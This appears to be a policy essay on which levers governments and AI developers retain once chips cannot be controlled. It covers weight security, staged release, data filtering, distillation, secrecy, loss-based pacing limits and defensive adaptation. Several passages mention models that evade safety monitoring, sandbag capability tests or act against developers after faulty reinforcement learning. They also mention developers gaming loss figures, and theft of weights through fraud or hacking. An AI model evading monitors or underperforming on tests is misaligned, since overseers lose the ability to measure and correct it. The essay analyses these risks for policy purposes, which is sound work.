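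Barnett lists 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI and rates how hard each would be to reverse. He rates continued algorithmic progress "almost impossible" to reverse and untracked hardware only "difficult". He does not argue separately for the first rating, but the difference between information and objects supports it. Inspectors can find and remove chips, which also wear out eventually. A published method exists in papers, code and people's memories all over the world, so it would still be available if a government confiscated some of the copies. The rating is less convincing for a method that a single company has kept secret, because the company can still withhold it.

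### Enforcement, freedom and power

A treaty of this kind would require states to let rivals inspect some of their most sensitive sites. Military data centres may contain AI chips, and a state that expects a ban could stockpile more before it begins. A cluster of 320 H100s draws only about 400 kilowatts, excluding cooling, so satellite images and power records might not reveal it on a military base. If states did not trust the monitoring, they could switch chips off and let inspectors confirm this, but then no one could use those chips.

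Barnett points to the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep mistrust. This shows that rivals can agree to inspections when they fear the alternative enough. But missiles are easier to count than secret training runs, and missile designs don't become ten times more efficient every year. States would also have to respond to violations, in extreme cases with military force, and leaders might not want to risk a war over a computing cluster whose purpose they could not prove.

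Restrictions on research would limit scientific freedom even if they worked. A better way of adjusting a network's weights can improve a medical image classifier as well as a frontier model, so officials could not cleanly separate dangerous research from the rest. Barnett wants the restrictions to be narrow but leaves their scope open. A vague rule could discourage harmless work, and innocent researchers would have to explain their work to the government. Supporters can answer that states already keep nuclear weapons research secret, but far more people work on AI, most of them for peaceful purposes.

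Putting chips into a few monitored data centres would also concentrate power. A few American companies already own most AI compute. A university that rented chips because it was not allowed to buy them would depend on a cloud company and on whoever regulated that company. A cap would let countries with strong models keep using them while stopping others from training their own. Inspections by rival states might restrain a government that wanted to misuse its control, but they would do more to protect those states than to protect the government's own citizens.

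## What governments and developers can control other than chips

Models as capable as today's best will probably fit on a gaming graphics card within a year or so, and no government can monitor every such card. Governments and developers can still guard the weights of dangerous models, choose what those models learn, keep training methods secret and delay the most capable models. Most of these measures stop working once somebody publishes or steals the weights. After that, defenders have to make attacks that use the models harder to carry out.

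### Guarding the weights

Someone who steals a model's weights gets the result of its training without needing the chips used to train it. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) lists 38 ways to steal weights, from bribing staff to hacking servers, and defines five levels of security. A developer at the highest level should be able to withstand attacks by the most capable states.

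When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it began limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Copying a one-terabyte file takes about two hours at one gigabit per second but nine days at 10 megabits per second, which gives security staff time to notice. Efficiency gains weaken this defence because smaller files take less time to copy. The 16 GB model that fits on a gaming card would take about three and a half hours at the slower speed. Anthropic aimed its measures mainly at criminals and other non-state groups, and did not expect them to stop the most sophisticated attackers.

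Good security can protect a model from theft, however little hardware the model needs. But the security has to hold for as long as the model is dangerous, because a single theft is irreversible. It also can't stop another developer from publishing an equivalent model.

### Deciding who may use a model

A developer can release a model in stages, starting with people who will use it for defence. Anthropic does this with Claude Mythos 5, its strongest model for cybersecurity. *US clears limited return of Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes it as the same underlying model as the public Claude Fable 5, but with some safeguards lifted. Only vetted organisations can use it, through the Project Glasswing programme.

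In June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, on national security grounds, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). To be sure of complying, Anthropic shut off both models for every customer on 12 June. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls and notes that AI developers may now need ways to check their users' nationality.

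The restrictions lasted less than three weeks. In late June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for more than 100 American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, without publicly explaining how it chose them. *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026) reported that a new OpenAI model had a limited release the same day. On 30 June, the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both Anthropic models. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and fix them, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026).

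The order worked overnight, and the government did not have to find or seize any chips. That was possible only because Anthropic held the weights and ran the models on computers it could control. The order could not affect GLM-5.2, the Chinese open-weight model that came out the same month and was only about four months behind on short hacking tasks. Kitson (2026) reports in *US AI restrictions could give Chinese competitors an edge* that American companies such as Coinbase and Shopify were already using Chinese open-weight models to cut costs.

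The order also took Mythos 5 away from defenders for two weeks. If downloadable models catch up in four to ten months, a government that blocks a closed model for everyone shortens the time defenders have to prepare. Restoring access for critical infrastructure first was a better approach, though other organisations could not know why they were left out.

### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

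A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot control who uses them, but it can choose what the model learns before release. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text related to biological threats from the training data of models with 6.9 billion weights. Filtering added less than 1 percent to the training compute, and the filtered models did about as well as unfiltered ones on unrelated tests. The filtered models still resisted learning the removed material after further training on 300 million tokens of it.

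That is much stronger protection than training a model to refuse harmful requests, but it does not depend on compute being scarce. By the rule of six FLOP per weight per token, the further training took about 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP, or less than nine hours on one H100, and an attacker could train for many times longer. Finding enough accurate specialist text would be harder, and the experiments do not show how much it would take to restore the knowledge completely.

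The filtered models could also use dangerous information in the prompt, so someone with a search engine could supply some of what filtering had removed. Filtering is therefore most useful for knowledge that is hard to find or put together. It is much less useful against hacking, because a model that understands ordinary software well has already learned most of what it needs to attack that software.

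Filtering training data still works when a model runs on ordinary hardware, because every copy of the weights has the same gap in knowledge. But it protects the public only if every developer of a capable open-weight model does it, since people could otherwise use an unfiltered model of similar ability.

### Limiting distillation

A follower who cannot get a closed model's weights can still train a student model on the model's answers. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. If the answers averaged 1,000 tokens, they would total more than 16 billion tokens, compared with 10 billion in the earlier distillation example.

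The average was about 670 exchanges per account, which could pass for ordinary heavy use. To detect such a campaign, a company has to look for patterns across accounts, such as similar prompts or shared payment details. It can also check customers' identities and hide the model's full reasoning, which leaves less material for training a student model. Each measure has a drawback. Blocking suspicious patterns, for example, may also block researchers who send a model thousands of similar questions to test it for bias or dangerous behaviour.

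Developers' terms of use generally forbid customers to train competing models on their models' outputs. This gives the developer grounds to close accounts, but a lawsuit against a foreign company that used false names is unlikely to achieve much. Some American lawmakers want to impose sanctions on foreign companies that distil models without permission. Sanctions would hurt a company less if it had already lost access to American chips and customers. A government would also have to prove where a model's training data came from, which is difficult because so much text on the public web comes from AI models.

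Limits on distillation protect only skills that open-weight models still lack, such as writing exploits as well as the best closed models do. Once an open-weight model has the skill, anyone can download the model and distill from it without needing an account that somebody could close.

### Keeping training methods secret

Keeping methods secret delays other groups that want to train their own models. If efficiency improves 10× a year, a company that withholds methods that make training three times as efficient delays them by almost six months. The delay lasts only until the methods leak or someone else discovers them, and employees take what they know to their next job.

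China is considering export controls on some AI methods. Its draft of 16 October 2026 lists 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. The draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not using them through websites, apps or programming interfaces, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026). It exempts technology that is already public through papers or open-source releases, and it would simplify licensing for open-source exports. The commerce ministry expects most AI technology to stay freely exportable. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026).

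These exemptions leave open the main ways efficiency gains spread. China Telecom's 32-page manual for training on Huawei chips and the weights of Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro are all public. The draft would matter much more if officials began refusing licences for new open-weight releases, because most leading open-weight models are Chinese.

Secrecy also harms science, because university researchers cannot check or improve methods that companies have not published. Small laboratories lose more than large ones, which have the resources to rediscover what others keep secret. A norm of delaying publication only for unusually dangerous work would do less harm, but like treaty limits on research, it would need a clear line between dangerous and harmless methods.

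Outside scrutiny also suffers, as Anthropic's redactions from METR's assessment showed. Companies kept their training compute secret, so outsiders had to guess it. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) notes that most of Anthropic's 2026 models used far less compute than outsiders had estimated. Lawmakers who relied on those estimates would have expected a threshold of 10^26 FLOP to cover more models than it does.

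Companies can give outsiders some useful information without revealing their methods. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published how their pretraining loss changed over time, but not how they achieved those changes. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that publishing the figures helps competitors see more clearly where OpenAI stands. He thought shared safety measures were urgent enough to justify that.

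### A speed limit based on loss

Pachocki published the figures to support a proposal for slowing the development of the most capable models, or "pacing the frontier". The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when AIs above a specified capability level are developed in a given jurisdiction. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition for an international framework to do this. Such a framework is necessary because a company that slows down alone expects its rivals to overtake it, a problem described in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In September, Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*.

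In November he proposed "common limits" based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Developers would commit not to cross each limit until they reached a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. One milestone would be developing a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble.

To measure loss, a developer gives the model text it has not seen and records the probability p that the model assigned to each token that actually came next. The loss is the average of

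−ln p,

and perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A model that gives the correct token a probability of one half every time has a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2. It is as uncertain as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens. In the passage that Davidmanheim (2026) quotes in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. GPT-4o's loss was about 0.90 by OpenAI's measure, which corresponds to a typical probability of 41 percent if OpenAI also uses natural logarithms.

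Predicting text well requires many of the abilities people want from a language model. For example, being able to work out the answer helps a model predict the last line of a proof or the output of a program. Loss therefore tends to fall as models become more capable. If a better algorithm lets a developer train an equally good model with a tenth of the compute, the FLOP count falls but the loss stays the same, so lawmakers would have to lower a compute threshold but could leave a limit on loss unchanged.

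A METR employee quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) made the same point, saying that loss is much better than compute alone because efficiency gains account for so much of the acceleration in AI research. Developers can also forecast loss before a training run, so they could tell whether a planned run was likely to cross a limit. Scores on ordinary tests are harder to forecast, as *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* explains.

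### Kaplan's three objections

On 4 December, Kaplan replied for Anthropic. He welcomed the idea of shared measures but saw three problems with basing a limit on loss.

His first objection is that loss measures only pretraining, not what a model later learns from reinforcement learning. The table lists OpenAI's losses, as reported by Faisal, alongside scores on Anthropic's internal capability index.

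| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) credits reinforcement learning with much of o3's 22-point gain over GPT-4o. Compute thresholds have a similar weakness. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* notes that pretraining took 90 to 99 percent of training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act, and that regulators' methods often leave out the compute used for newer techniques, such as generating synthetic data.

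Don't Worry About the Vase points out that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, the loss of OpenAI's models barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A limit on loss set at GPT-4's level would therefore have allowed most of the company's progress in that period. It would have a larger effect now, because loss has fallen quickly since GPT-5.3.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under a limit on loss. He compared 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, using a loss measure that does not depend on how a model splits text into tokens. Among models with equal loss, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open-weight models as a group. A limit on loss would therefore leave about 52 percent of the usual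 pace, with a 95 percent interval of 35 to 75 percent. Ivanov warned that the result might not apply to closed models. Companies would also put more effort into reinforcement learning if a limit blocked other improvements, so the real slowdown could be smaller.

Kaplan's second objection is that a developer could make its loss look worse without making the model weaker. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that never writes the letter Z gives it a probability of zero, so its loss on any text containing Z is infinite (−ln 0), but it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would easily notice that trick, but they might have to read the training code and data to find subtler ones. They could also give the model a little extra training to bring out abilities the developer had hidden.

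Even when developers report their losses honestly, the figures are hard to compare. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic splits text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its loss per token and would make its models look closer to a common limit. An auditor can correct for this by adding up the loss over a whole passage. If one model reads the passage as 200 tokens with an average loss of 0.9 and another reads it as 300 tokens with an average of 0.6, both losses total 180, so the models predict the passage equally well. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build a shared set of test passages.

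Third, a limit on pretraining could push companies towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that Anthropic uses several thousand reinforcement learning environments (sets of tasks in which a model earns rewards). The company has evidence that faulty environments contributed to some recent incidents.

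Larsen and colleagues add a problem that matters more for chip control. Companies would keep finding better training methods while a limit stopped them from using those methods in larger models. After six months of efficiency gains at 10× a year, a group that stole the unused methods could train the same model on about a third of the chips. Larsen and colleagues would therefore also limit research on algorithms, but they support Pachocki's proposal even without that limit, provided a reasonable third party judges compliance. They expect the extra time to be worth more than the faster progress that might follow it.

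### Limits based on what a model can do

In addition to loss, Kaplan proposes tracking how capable the finished model is, whether it can evade safety monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors would work inside companies to check the results on models that the public cannot use. Faisal connects this plan to Dario Amodei's proposal that companies wait a set number of days after training a frontier-advancing model before using it for AI research. In late November, Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by six weeks over concerns that AI was improving itself.

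Tests of the finished model detect progress from both pretraining and reinforcement learning, and they don't need adjusting when algorithms improve. But they come only after training, when somebody could already steal the weights, and a model might perform badly on purpose. Loss and compute can give an earlier warning, so auditors would do better to use all three than to rely on one.

None of these limits can stop a group that trains a model in secret, because nobody would know to test it. They affect when a capability first appears. If the leading company delays a model by six weeks and nobody else gets there first, everyone who wants to copy it has to wait six weeks longer. A unilateral American delay of a year would gain less than a year, since Chinese developers are probably only seven or eight months behind. The limits would also do nothing about dangerous models that people can already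 download.

### Using the time before a capability spreads

Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), she argues that governments should use this time to prepare because they cannot expect to restrict the capability permanently. Based on the lags measured so far, the buffer is about four to ten months for downloadable models and somewhat longer for models that fit on one gaming graphics card.

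One way to prepare for biological weapons is to screen orders for synthetic DNA. Someone who wants to build a virus usually buys its DNA from a company that makes it to order. The company can compare each order with the genes of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. These checks work the same way whether the customer designed the virus with a large data centre or a laptop.

However, screening programs have to keep up with AI. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) used AI to design more than 70,000 variants of 72 dangerous proteins. Existing screening programs missed many of the variants. After updates, the programs caught on average about 97 percent of the variants that seemed most likely to work. Nobody made the proteins, so it is unclear how many would have been dangerous. The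 updates took months, which is fast enough for the adaptation buffer.

Getting every DNA supplier to screen orders properly is harder. In a 2023 test, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 companies, and 36 sent them. The 2024 US screening framework applied only to buyers with federal research funding, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it. A customer can also split an order between companies that don't share records, or make DNA on a benchtop machine. Governments would have to require screening on those machines and by every supplier, because an attacker needs only one that doesn't screen.

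Defenders against hacking can use AI to find and fix software flaws before attackers have equally good models. Results from 2026 are an early test of whether they can do this fast enough. Researchers and companies had recorded more than 100,000 flaws by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, as Clubic reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026). The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Attackers still exploit about 1.4 percent of recorded flaws, so the number they exploit has also doubled, to roughly 1,400.

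Large companies can fix flaws quickly. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 in October alone, more than in any full year before 2026, and credits language models for the volume, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (October 2026). Much of the world's software depends on smaller teams or volunteers, who have been far slower. VulnCheck reviewed Anthropic's public list of flaws found by AI and counted 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026).

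Some of those reports were probably recent, and maintainers may have fixed flaws that the list did not yet mark as fixed. But even if they made all 217 repairs in a single month, fixing the rest at that rate would take almost two years, more than twice as long as the adaptation buffer. AI can write many of the repairs, but somebody still has to check that they do not break anything else. Each published fix also shows attackers where the flaw was, so hospitals and other users who are slow to install it become easier targets.

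Maintainers do not have to fix every flaw in time, because attackers use so few of them. They can start with software that runs critical services and with flaws that are easy to exploit. Many flaws go unused only because few people have the skill to write exploits for them, so this order of work may become less reliable as downloadable models improve.
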